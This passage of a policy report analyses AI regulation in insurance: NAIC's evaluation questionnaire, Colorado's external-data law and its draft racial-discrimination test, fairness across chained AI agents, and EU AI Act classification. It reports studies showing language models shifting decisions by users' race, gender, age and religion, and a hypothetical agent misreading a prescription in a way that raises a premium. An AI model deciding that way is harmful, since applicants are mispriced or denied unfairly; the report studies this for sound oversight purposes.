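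### The dispute over ordinary statistical models

The biggest disagreement was about generalized linear models, the standard pricing tool. ACLI wanted regulators to leave them out, along with similar models whose workings are easy to inspect. It argued that insurers understand these models well, that regulators may already review them in other ways, and that including them would greatly increase reporting for little benefit. It also cited EIOPA, which had concluded that the risks of such models come mainly from governance and business practices, not from their structure.

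The burden is real, since a large insurer may have hundreds of these models. But EIOPA's conclusion is a poor reason to leave them out of this questionnaire, because Exhibit B covers governance and business practices. The claim that regulators already review the models is also weaker for ACLI's members, because states generally don't approve individual life insurance premiums as they do car and home rates.

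The working group heard a panel of actuarial organisations on the subject in July, then settled on a compromise. Version 5.0 keeps these models in scope, but Exhibit A counts them separately, so regulators can decide to ask nothing more about them. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* said the September change broadened the pilot, although ACLI's complaint in July shows that the earlier version already covered such models.

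The life insurance workflow supports the regulators' position. Its risk scorer could easily be a generalized linear model, and excluding such models from review would leave out the part that turned "long-term" into a 50% surcharge. A better way to reduce the burden would be to exempt models that a regulator has already reviewed, unless some of their inputs come from a generative model, which could supply wrong facts to a sound formula.

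### The vote planned for Dallas

The working group planned to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days and on version 6.0 for 14 days, then consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting, which opened in Dallas on 14 November 2026. It is unclear whether the regulators adopted it there, and the final text may differ from version 5.0.

NAIC adoption of the supplement would have a limited effect. The supplement creates no new duties for insurers, and version 5.0 says so explicitly about the written program. States can already ask most of these questions under their examination powers, as the pilot showed. Adoption would mainly encourage the other states to ask them in the same way, so insurers would not have to answer many different versions.

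### California's survey

California took part in the pilot and is also running its own survey. Its Department of Insurance announced the survey in November 2026 to find out how insurers use and govern AI, what role suppliers play and how AI affects insurers' operations. Answers are due by 30 December, and a public workshop on 15 December will cover subjects such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the results to decide whether it needs more consumer safeguards, transparency standards or guidance.

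The survey could show how common agents are in one of the largest insurance markets if the department separates agents from other generative AI and publishes the totals. The pilot covered too few companies to show this. California will also require insurers to assess how AI could affect their finances over the long term, alongside climate and cyber risks, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

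### The federal order against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to restrain state regulation of AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal grants, including money for broadband, from states with AI laws. The White House said it wouldn't target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. By June 2026 it had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, as Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*.

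An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act makes both arguments harder to win against insurance rules. A common constitutional argument is that a state law burdens trade between states, but Congress expressly consented to state regulation of insurance in that Act. The Act also provides that a federal statute overrides a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance only if the federal statute relates specifically to insurance.

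This protects the laws that examiners enforce when they use the bulletin, such as the bans on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. It gives much less protection to a general AI law that also covers insurers. Colorado's section on insurers' use of external consumer data has a strong claim to protection, but the state's broader Act on automated decisions doesn't. A state law that regulated AI companies, and not the insurers that buy from them, would also have a weaker claim, because courts connect the "business of insurance" mainly with the relationship between an insurer and its policyholders.

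The McCarran-Ferguson Act doesn't protect a state's federal grants, so a state could still lose money over its AI laws. It also doesn't stop Congress from passing an AI law that names insurance. The administration has urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with its approach, but members of both parties strongly criticized a bipartisan House draft in June 2026. For insurers and state regulators, the most important detail in any such bill will be whether it mentions insurance.

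## Colorado's test for unfair discrimination

In 2021 Colorado's legislature passed a statute on insurers' use of outside data and predictive models, and in 2023 the state's Division of Insurance drafted a statistical test for racial discrimination in life insurance. The Division has never adopted that test. Life, car and health insurers file yearly reports on how they guard against discrimination, but they have no official way to measure it.

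### What the 2021 law forbids

Section 10-3-1104.9 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), bans unfair discrimination based on race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression. The list omits age and income, although Consumer Reports, in its *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021), had described the bill as protecting people from unfair discrimination based on income. The ban applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims management, reviews of medical treatment and methods of reimbursement.

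Insurers also may not use external consumer data (ECDIS), such as credit scores, purchasing habits, social media habits, home ownership, education and court records, or a model that relies on them, in a way that unfairly discriminates. Use is unfairly discriminatory when the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, the use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, and the outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

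This definition does not require intent, so for these data Colorado has settled the national argument over whether proxy discrimination must be intentional. The legislature left the third part of the definition vague. If a credit-based model sets one group's premiums 12% higher and that group's claims cost 5% more, an insurer and a regulator could still disagree about whether the other seven percentage points are reasonable.

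The legislature also tied the ban on misusing outside data to rules that the commissioner adopts. An insurer could argue that this ban has little force until the Division adopts a test. The general ban on unfair discrimination is not tied to such rules.

This law defines an "algorithm" as any computational process that informs human decisions in insurance. It therefore covers an agent that only recommends a price, even if an underwriter approves that price. Colorado's general law on automated decisions has many more exclusions.

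The law does not apply to title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial insurance, though it covers some small business policies with premiums of $10,000 a year or less. Insurers don't have to ask anyone's race. Life insurers may use medical information, family history and similar information without testing it if it has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to the risk of death or illness. They lose this exemption if the same model also uses outside consumer data.

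The life insurer that misread the prednisone prescription might therefore have nothing to test, because its agents used medical records, a prescription history and a driving record, which the Division's 2023 draft classes as traditional underwriting factors. If the data gatherer could search the web, and the risk scorer used what it found on the applicant's social media, the insurer would be using external consumer data. It would then need to test that model's medical inputs as well as the social media data. One change to an agent's permissions can bring a workflow under the rules, and the insurer may not notice unless the action log records every source the agent consults.

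The exemption for medical information is also a poor defence for mistakes. If an agent records a ten-day prescription as long-term treatment, that record has no direct relationship to the applicant's risk of death.

### Regulation 10-1-1

The Colorado Division of Insurance's main rule under this law is Regulation 10-1-1, *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*. It has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and an amendment extended it to private car insurers and health benefit plans from 15 October 2025. Insurers that use external consumer data must set up a framework for determining whether the data, or models that use them, could lead to racial discrimination. An earlier draft of the amendment would also have covered the other protected characteristics, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management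 Obligations* (2025), but the Division dropped that change.

The framework has these main parts:

- Governance: the board or one of its committees oversees the framework, senior managers answer for it, and a working group brings together departments such as legal, underwriting, actuarial and data science.
- Inventory: the insurer lists every external data source and every model that uses one, with its version, purpose and outputs, and explains material changes.
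- Documentation: the insurer records how it designs, tests and monitors models, how it watches for drift and how it selects suppliers. It remains responsible for what suppliers provide.
- Complaints: after an adverse decision, people must get the information they need to take meaningful action.
- Medical decisions: when these data or models inform a health insurer's decision to modify or refuse requested care, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for it.

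The inventory would help an examiner trace a workflow of agents, because it lists outputs as well as models. If the risk scorer's inputs match the document reader's outputs, the examiner can see that the scorer depends on the reader. But a document reader that handles only medical records need not appear in the inventory.

The 2025 amendment also introduced a weakness. The original version required insurers to build systems that would remedy unfair discrimination "if detected". The new one refers to discrimination detected through quantitative testing that the Division has established, but the Division hasn't established any. Debevoise wrote in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) that the new wording augments the duty to remedy discrimination. But read literally, the new wording suspends that duty until a testing rule exists, although the statute's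 general ban still applies.

### Reports that few people can read

Car and health insurers had to file a progress report by 1 December 2025 and their first full compliance report by 1 July 2026. They then report every year, as life insurers do each December. Each report must cover 13 parts of the framework in at most ten pages. An officer signs it to attest that the company complies, or the company submits a corrective action plan. An insurer that uses no external consumer data sends only a signed statement saying so.

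No findings from these reports appear to be public. In slides for its *SMART Act Hearing* (2026), the Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies told legislators in January that life insurers had filed their second annual reports and that the first filings from car and health insurers had arrived. The department did not say how many insurers used external data, how many had filed corrective plans or whether any had found discrimination.

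The statute treats the documents insurers give the Division under it as trade secrets, so nobody can obtain them through the state's open records law or use them as evidence in a private lawsuit. But the commissioner may publish data in aggregated or de-identified form. The Division already publishes the share of premiums that each dental insurer spends on patient care. It could at least publish how many insurers use external consumer data and how many could not attest to compliance.

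Until July 2025 the law also required the Division to report to legislators any changes in insurance rates that resulted from the bans. The department's January slides for its *SMART Act Hearing* (2025) contain no such figures.

### The draft test of 2023

The Colorado Division of Insurance released its draft testing rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, on 27 September 2023 and took comments until 26 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The draft covered life insurers that use external consumer data in underwriting. Its test was a short series of regressions that checked only for differences by race and ethnicity.

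The insurer begins by estimating each applicant's race from their name and address, because it usually hasn't asked. The draft prescribes a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) with four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander (API) and white. In outline, the calculation is:

P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

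Suppose that 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 60% are white and 10% are Hispanic. Her first name is twice as common among Black people as in the other two groups, and a Black person is three times as likely as a person in either of those groups to live in her area. Multiplying these figures gives 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 1.8 for Black, 0.6 for white and 0.1 for Hispanic. Dividing each by their total, 2.5, gives a 72% chance that she is Black, 24% that she is white and 4% that she is Hispanic. The draft then uses a yes-or-no variable for each group, but it has no rule for converting a probability such as 72% into a yes or a no.

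Next, the insurer compares approvals with a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes with two values:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁·Hispanic + b₂·Black + b₃·API + c·controls

Here p is the chance of approval, and white applicants are the baseline. The insurer may control for the type of policy, the sum insured, age, gender and tobacco use. A p-value below 0.05 for a group's coefficient means that, if the group made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance less than one time in twenty. The insurer then converts the coefficient into percentage points by comparing the predicted chances of approval with that group's variable switched on and off. If the gap is five points or more, the insurer must look for the cause.

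The comparison of premiums works in a similar way, with an ordinary linear regression:

premium per $1,000 of cover = a + b₁·Hispanic + b₂·Black + b₃·API + c·controls

Here the draft tests significance against white customers, but its 5% threshold is measured against the average for all policies. That average includes the group being tested, so a group can pay at least 5% more than white customers and still fall below the threshold. If 70% of customers are white and pay $2.00, and 30% are Black and pay $2.12, Black customers pay 6% more than white customers but only 4.1% more than the average of $2.036, and the insurer could stop testing.

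When a gap crosses either threshold, the insurer runs two more regressions to find out which data caused it. Both include every underwriting variable, and the second adds estimated race. If the coefficient for owning a home is 0.40 in the first regression and 0.25 in the second, part of the apparent effect of owning a home came from its correlation with race. The draft would deem that variable, and any model that uses it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would have to fix the problem immediately and show that the fix worked.

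The draft sets no tolerance for this last comparison. Two regressions on the same data almost never produce identical coefficients, so if the draft is read literally, nearly every external variable would fail once an insurer reached this stage. A usable rule would need to set a minimum difference, as the earlier steps do.

### From a temporary waiver to an open-ended one

Under the draft, insurers would have sent their first results to the Colorado Division of Insurance by 1 April 2024. In January 2025 the Division was still working with life insurance experts and data scientists on a method. *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, which the Division reissued in October 2025, excused life insurers from describing quantitative tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports. The Division stated that it would expect descriptions after that.

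The Division then abandoned that date. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the Division reissued the bulletin for life, car and health insurers on 10 June 2026 and waived the description until it formally adopts testing rules for each type of insurance. Life insurers' reports due on 1 December 2026 therefore didn't need to describe any tests.

Car insurance may get a rule first. By January 2026, car insurers had proposed their own testing framework, and some had given the Division comprehensive pricing and underwriting data to use in developing one.

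### How two small gaps become a large one

Even without official status, the draft's thresholds are useful for judging a workflow of agents. Suppose two agents screen life insurance applications one after the other, and an applicant must pass both to get cover:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the first agent | 96% | 92% | 4 points |
| Passed by the second agent, out of those it receives | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
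| Approved | 91.2% | 83.7% | 7.5 points |

An insurer that tested each agent separately against the draft's five-point threshold would clear both. But the workflow as a whole fails, because its gap is 7.5 points. If a₁ and a₂ are the two pass rates for group A, and b₁ and b₂ those for group B, the final gap is:

a₁a₂ − b₁b₂ = a₁(a₂ − b₂) + b₂(a₁ − b₁)

With these numbers, the final gap is 0.96 × 4 + 0.91 × 4, or about 7.5 points. When pass rates are high, the final gap is close to the sum of the individual gaps. In longer chains, even smaller gaps can add up to a large one. If six agents each pass 99% of group A and 98% of group B, the final gap is 5.6 points.

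Computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento studied this problem in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). Their main standard is individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances. Formally, the chances of persons x and y may differ by no more than d(x, y), a measure of how different they are for that purpose. Dwork and Ilvento showed that components that each meet this standard don't necessarily form a fair system. If two steps each allow a difference of d, the chance of passing both can differ by nearly 2d, although the limit for x and y is still d. They also showed that common measures of group fairness can mislead when decisions are combined.

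Dwork and Ilvento also showed that components which look unfair alone can form a fair system. If the second agent passed 95% of group B's applicants and 91% of group A's, both groups would have an approval rate of about 87.4%. An insurer that fixed only one of those agents would create a gap in approval rates. Equal totals can also conceal unfair treatment, since the second agent's higher pass rate for group B does not help the group B applicants whom the first agent wrongly rejects.

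The multiplication in the table works because the second agent's rates count only the applicants it receives. Insurers often test each agent on the same full set of files instead. The four pass rates then don't determine the final gap, because fewer applicants are rejected overall if the agents reject the same people than if they reject different people. With the rates in the table, the gap could be anywhere from zero to 12 points. Insurers can measure it reliably only by running the whole workflow.

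The draft gets this right because it measures the insurer's final decision, but it is much less useful for finding the agent responsible. The variable test checks whether external data stand in for race, so it might find nothing if the gap came from the way a document reader handles medical records. The insurer would need each agent's pass rate for each group, which it could calculate from the action log.

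The draft also covers only approvals and denials. If a coordinating agent sends more of group B's applications to a slow manual review, and some of those applicants give up, the approval test doesn't count them as denied.

Small insurers could also miss large gaps. With 1,000 applicants from group A and 50 from group B, a true gap of 7.5 points would usually not be statistically significant, and the draft would then require no further testing. But the draft requires insurers to add each year's applications to the earlier ones, so the test would become more sensitive over time.

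### How biased are language models?

The most relevant measurements come from decisions that resemble those in insurance. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested models on questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Users' race, gender and age consistently influenced the answers, even though the models could infer these traits only from the way the users wrote. Deciding who is eligible for benefits is similar to deciding who is eligible for insurance. A homeowner's own description of hail damage also contains clues to these traits, so an agent can still infer them after the name is deleted from the claim file.

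Explicit information about race and gender can have a large effect on a model's responses. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models' responses to the same scenarios with and without this information. The average size of the shift, regardless of direction, was 1.34 logits for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A logit is a unit of log-odds, and an upward shift of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance to about 98%. Much of that shift need not favour any particular group, but a statistical test showed that the models did respond more positively to some groups than others. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones.

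*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 19,800 outputs from 11 models on emergency calls that differed in the religious appearance, gender or race of the people involved. The models showed systematic bias when the severity of the incident was ambiguous, but the bias largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. Religious appearance had the largest effect, followed by gender and race. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin and race bias in English.

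This applies to the prednisone example, in which the document reader had to fill in a duration that the page didn't state. Bias is least likely to show when an insurer tests its agents on tidy, complete files. The insurer should test them on files with missing or conflicting details, in each language its customers use.

Bias also depends on the type of task. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found bias by background, gender and age when models had to make decisions, with particularly large effects in finance, but found summaries relatively unbiased. That supports using agents to summarise files for an underwriter, so long as they don't also make inferences such as "long-term", which are already decisions. The study measured the probability that a model assigns to its answers, which can shift without changing the final answer, so the bias in actual decisions may be smaller.

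The models in that study consistently favoured African-American, female and younger people. In Guey and colleagues' tests, some cues also pushed decisions in the opposite direction from the stereotype. An insurer can't predict which group an agent will disadvantage, and two agents may disadvantage different groups.

An inexpensive test is to run the same file twice, changing only the name or the writing style, and compare the decisions. This doesn't require estimating anyone's race, and it separates an agent's bias from real differences in risk. But it can't detect a gap that comes from the records. If one group's medical histories are more often scattered among several clinics, an agent that treats everyone alike will still misread that group's files more often. A comparison of final outcomes, such as the one in the draft, would detect this gap.

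### Objections to the test, and replies

Debevoise objects that using BIFSG to estimate every applicant's race introduces a significant error rate into the analysis. That is true, but random errors usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. Suppose 30% of the applicants labeled as group B belong to group A, and 5% of those labeled as group A belong to group B. The true gap of 7.5 points would then appear as 4.9, just under the threshold.

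The errors would harm insurers more if they were related to the outcome. For example, the method may label people in poorer areas as Black more often, and those people may have worse health whatever their race. An insurer could check for this by asking a sample of customers to volunteer their race, which the law neither requires nor forbids.

Insurers' deeper objection is that a gap in approvals can reflect real differences in risk. The traditional test compares rates with expected costs, which a gap in approvals alone does not measure. If group B applicants have more heart disease on average, an accurate underwriter will reject more of them. The draft's first regressions control for age and smoking but not for health.

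The first regressions are only a screen, and the variable test does include health and the other traditional factors, which partly answers the insurers' objection. But insurers are right that no step in the draft compares outcomes with losses. Under the statute, a negative outcome is unfair only if it exceeds the reasonable correlation with losses and costs, so a variable could fail the draft's test without being unfair under the law.

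A better test would compare predicted with actual losses for each group. If group B customers rated at 150% of standard mortality actually died at 120% of the standard rate, they would be paying too much, whatever the cause. Car insurers could run this test within a few years because accidents are frequent. Life insurers would have to wait longer, and they seldom learn what happened to people they rejected. Insurers could check AI agents faster by re-pricing a sample of each group's applications from the original records. Any part of the gap between groups that disappears when the agents' mistakes are corrected did not reflect a difference in risk.

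Consumer groups reply that a factor's ability to predict claims isn't enough to justify its use. Consumer Reports called insurers' use of credit history, education and occupation "highly questionable", and the Consumer Federation of America (2021) argued that credit scores tend to raise premiums for consumers of colour. A test based on losses would still allow such a factor if it predicted claims well enough, which is consistent with the 2021 law because that law takes losses into account.

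Insurers have not opposed testing itself. ACLI, the life insurers' trade association, drafted its own testing rule, and the American Academy of Actuaries sent the Division comments on that draft in its *Life Subcommittee Comments to Colorado on Proposed ACLI Regulation*. A test that an industry designs for itself may be easy to pass, but for car insurance the Division can check this by running the car insurers' framework and a version of its own 2023 method on data that some of those insurers have already supplied, and seeing which gaps each method misses.

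## Which insurance systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system by its purpose, whereas Colorado's 2021 law depends on what data an insurer uses. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include, at point 5(c), "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. The life insurance workflow that misread the ten-day prescription is therefore high-risk. An agent that prices home insurance or settles a hail claim is not high-risk, regardless of how much it decides without human involvement.

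According to the Act's preamble, AI systems used in life and health insurance can affect people's livelihoods and lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May. The guidelines are not binding, and their examples could still change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

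### What point 5(c) covers

The Commission reads "risk assessment" as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, or on what terms. Pricing means the methods an insurer uses to set premiums. The Act joins the two with "and", but a system that does only one of them still qualifies as high-risk, because a risk assessment alone can lead an insurer to refuse cover.

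The draft also defines life and health insurance broadly, to include accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions, and credit life policies, which pay off a loan if the borrower dies. It treats some group pricing as high-risk too, such as when a system predicts the yearly medical cost of a risk group and the result becomes the premium.

Systems that assess only companies fall outside the high-risk insurance category, which covers the assessment of natural persons. A tool with several purposes is high-risk if any of them is on the list, so a life insurance underwriting tool is still high-risk if its supplier also sells it for car insurance.

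### Car insurance, home insurance and claims

The Commission states that point 5(c) doesn't cover car or home insurance. Point 5(c) also doesn't cover systems that help design life insurance products without assessing individuals, or systems that handle complaints about health and life insurance decisions. Separate fraud detection systems are excluded too, but adding a fraud feature to a life underwriting system doesn't remove the high-risk label from the rest of that system.

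There is a reasonable case for limiting the high-risk category to life and health insurance. A driver who pays too much can switch insurers at the next renewal. But the prednisone applicant might discover the error ten years into her policy, when any new insurer would charge her more because she is older and perhaps less healthy.

The case against limiting the high-risk list to life and health insurance is that people often can't go without other kinds. Car insurance is compulsory across the EU, and mortgage lenders usually want the house insured. EIOPA tells insurers to consider whether a type of insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion when they judge an AI system's impact. Car insurance would rank high on both. The Commission can add uses that meet the Act's conditions to Annex III through secondary legislation, so extending the list to car insurance might not need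 a new law.

Leaving out health insurance claims is harder to justify. Point 5 covers access to and "enjoyment" of essential services, and the Commission accepts that claims systems may affect the enjoyment of health insurance. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation may be far worse off than one who pays 10% too much. But checking whether a policy covers a bill doesn't assess a risk or set a price, so the Commission's reading fits the text. Including claims would require changing the list. As things stand, the car and health claims that Allianz plans to automate with Anthropic would fall outside point 5(c).

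An AI agent that handles life insurance claims can count as high-risk. Suppose a policyholder dies a year after buying cover, and an agent rereads the application to decide whether a misstatement lets the insurer cancel the policy. If the agent considers whether the insurer would have accepted the policyholder's true risk, it is evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to revoke cover. That matches the Commission's definition of risk assessment, even though it happens during a claim.

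The Actuarial Association of Europe asked the Commission to classify systems by their autonomy and human oversight rather than by line of business, according to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026). That test would better reflect what agents change, since an agent that pays home claims on its own would get more scrutiny than a formula an actuary checks every year. But autonomy by itself is a poor measure of harm, because a low-autonomy risk score can still add 50% to someone's premium for 20 years.

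The association also wants an actuary's sign-off under Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers' governance and finances, to count as human oversight. That sign-off would be useful for a pricing formula, but it would not have helped the prednisone applicant, because the actuary reviews the formula and the underwriting policy, not each applicant's medical records.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

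Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes the high-risk label if its intended task is one of these:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured documents into structured data or finding duplicates;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a drafted text;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
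- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

All four exemptions are meant for systems that don't materially influence the outcome, and the Commission interprets them narrowly. In its example of visa applications, software that files documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it labels some of them "less useful". Giving an official the relevant legal rules counts as preparatory, but recommending an answer in the official's current case does not.

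A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour. Life underwriting is mostly profiling, so the risk scorer can't be exempt, however narrow its task. The Commission adds that sorting people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling if nobody draws a prediction from it. That would be hard to argue for an insurer that reads premiums from an age table, because the table uses age to predict death. The actuaries have asked for practical guidance on this point.

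Human review matters much less to the AI Act's high-risk classification than to the tests described earlier. Under Colorado's draft rules and Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision can fall outside the rules if an underwriter does a real review. Under the AI Act, a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for, though the reviewer's role can help show that the system's task is only procedural or preparatory. The scorer would still be high-risk even if the underwriter read all eighty pages of medical records. Article 14 requires human oversight once a system is high-risk.

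Suppliers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their assessment, give it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept the register but removed the entry in which suppliers summarised their grounds. The public will be able to see that a supplier considers its document reader a narrow procedural tool, but won't see the supplier's reasons.

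### Classifying the life insurance workflow

If each of the seven parts were a separate product, the likely results would be:

| Part | Likely class on its own | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Exempt if it only orders the steps | It performs a procedural task, unless it ranks applicants or picks which ones a person sees |
| Document reader | Exempt if it copies facts; high-risk if it infers "long-term" | Structuring text is procedural, but judging someone's health is profiling |
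| Data gatherer | Outside the Act if it is a script | A script that follows fixed instructions isn't an AI system |
| Risk scorer | High-risk, unless it is too simple to count as AI | It predicts a person's risk of death |
| Pricing step | Outside the Act | People wrote all its rules |
| Checking agent | High-risk | It evaluates a specific case and recommends approval |
| Letter writer | Probably exempt | It puts a finished decision into words |

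The exemption for tools that improve completed human work does not cover the checking agent, because the agent checks other software. The Commission accepts systems that flag errors in finished work as an example of this exemption, but only if a person did the work.

The European Commission, however, would classify the parts together. When the joint outputs of several AI systems materially influence an individual decision, it treats them as a single system, and a module that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. The draft applies this explicitly to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions". The seven-part workflow is therefore one high-risk system, whether the document reader copied a fact or made an inference.

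A component can stay exempt only if it is separable and doesn't feed or structure outputs that materially influence the case. The letter writer might qualify, since it runs after the decision. The document reader can't, because the scorer relies on its entries.

Treating the workflow as one system also makes it less important whether statistical models count as AI. The actuaries want the Commission to confirm that generalized linear models and mortality tables don't. The Commission's earlier guidelines on the definition of AI give them some support, because they exclude some established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, when those methods do only basic data processing. But the draft's example of a high-risk system relies on mortality tables to assess life insurance applicants. Even if the Commission agrees with the actuaries, a workflow in which a language model supplies the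 formula's inputs would still contain AI and assess risk.

This approach has a practical advantage over the American questionnaire, which covers each high-risk model separately. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. If the system is the whole workflow, an insurer can't comply just by showing that each step is accurate on its own.

### What the high-risk label requires

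The supplier has most of the duties:

- Risk management: it identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
- Data quality: its training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and it must look for bias.
- Logging: the system automatically records events, so that someone can trace what happened.
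- Documentation: it gives authorities evidence that the system complies and gives deployers instructions for use.
- Performance: the system must be accurate, robust and secure, and people must be able to oversee it.

An insurer that builds the workflow itself is both supplier and deployer. Article 25 covers the harder case of an insurer that adapts someone else's system. Suppliers of life and health insurance systems check their own compliance, and among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside body to do this. Breaches of most of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

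The data quality duty applies to the data used to develop and test the system, so it doesn't require the applicant's clinic to keep good records. It does affect the choice of test files, because a set of tidy, complete files doesn't represent the ones the document reader will process.

Insurers can look for bias more easily if they know people's ethnicity or health, which the GDPR protects as special categories of data. The amending law allows suppliers and deployers to process such data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They may not pass the data on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. The permission also covers systems outside the high-risk class, so a home insurer could use it. Testing with these data may be more accurate than Colorado's method of guessing race from names and addresses, but the law doesn't require deployers,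 or suppliers of lower-risk systems, to do it.

Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. They must usually keep the logs for at least six months, though insurers keep them with the records that financial services law requires. Logs for a 20-year life policy should be kept much longer than six months, since the customer may not question the price until years after the agents set it.

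Life and health insurers are also among the few private companies that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Under Article 27, the insurer describes:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the insurer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

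For the life insurance workflow, a useful assessment would identify people whose records are long, scattered among clinics or in another language. It would also explain how the insurer will find and repay affected customers if the reader turns out to have been guessing durations. The insurer must notify the authority that supervises its use of AI, usually the national financial supervisor, but needn't publish the assessment. The amending law lets the insurer reuse parts of its data protection assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire. These changes will save effort, though the questionnaire could encourage insurers to give standard answers.

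### The new timetable

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending law, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for all the uses in Annex III. That law is separate from the proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR.

The legislators' main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. A supplier that follows official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still writing the rest.

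That is a good reason to delay duties that depend on technical benchmarks, such as the appropriate level of accuracy, but a weaker reason to delay the fundamental rights assessment, which an insurer could write without any standard. The delay leaves applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

The Act's high-risk rules won't apply to a private company's system already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. EU law also lets a supplier that has put one unit of a model on the market keep selling the same model under the old rules. An insurer that starts using its workflow in November 2027 could avoid the high-risk rules as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

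That could be many years for a statistical scorer. Agent workflows are likely to lose this protection sooner, because suppliers regularly replace their language models. The law doesn't specify whether replacing the model behind the document reader is a significant change. It should count as one, since a new model can read the same records differently, but an insurer could argue that replacing a component leaves the design unchanged. The Commission could settle the question in its final guidelines.

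### EIOPA's opinion on everything else

For systems outside the high-risk class, the AI Act requires little beyond telling customers when they are dealing with an AI system and supporting staff in learning about AI. Otherwise, existing insurance law applies, and EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains to national supervisors how to interpret it. The opinion creates no new requirements and draws on Solvency II, the directive on selling insurance, and the EU's rules on IT risk in finance.

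EIOPA expects insurers to first assess each system's impact, considering how many customers it affects, whether any are vulnerable, how sensitive the data are, how autonomously the system acts, and how it could affect the insurer's finances. They should then choose proportionate controls for fairness, data, record keeping, explanation, human oversight, accuracy and security. An agent that settles hail claims would be highly autonomous and affect customers directly, so it would need much stronger controls than a tool that searches the insurer's manuals, although the AI Act classes neither as high-risk.

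Several of EIOPA's expectations are directly relevant to agents. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy, and if a supplier won't reveal how its system works, the insurer should make up for this with contract terms, audits or its own tests. Insurers should give customers who ask a plain explanation of how an AI system influenced a decision that materially affects them. People harmed by an AI system need a way to complain, though EIOPA thinks insurers' existing complaints procedures will normally be enough.

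EIOPA also accepts that nobody can fully explain how some systems that process text or images reach an output. Where there is no suitable alternative, insurers may compensate with other measures, such as more human oversight. Human oversight works only if the reviewer looks at the evidence, such as photographs of the roof, and not just at the agent's summary.

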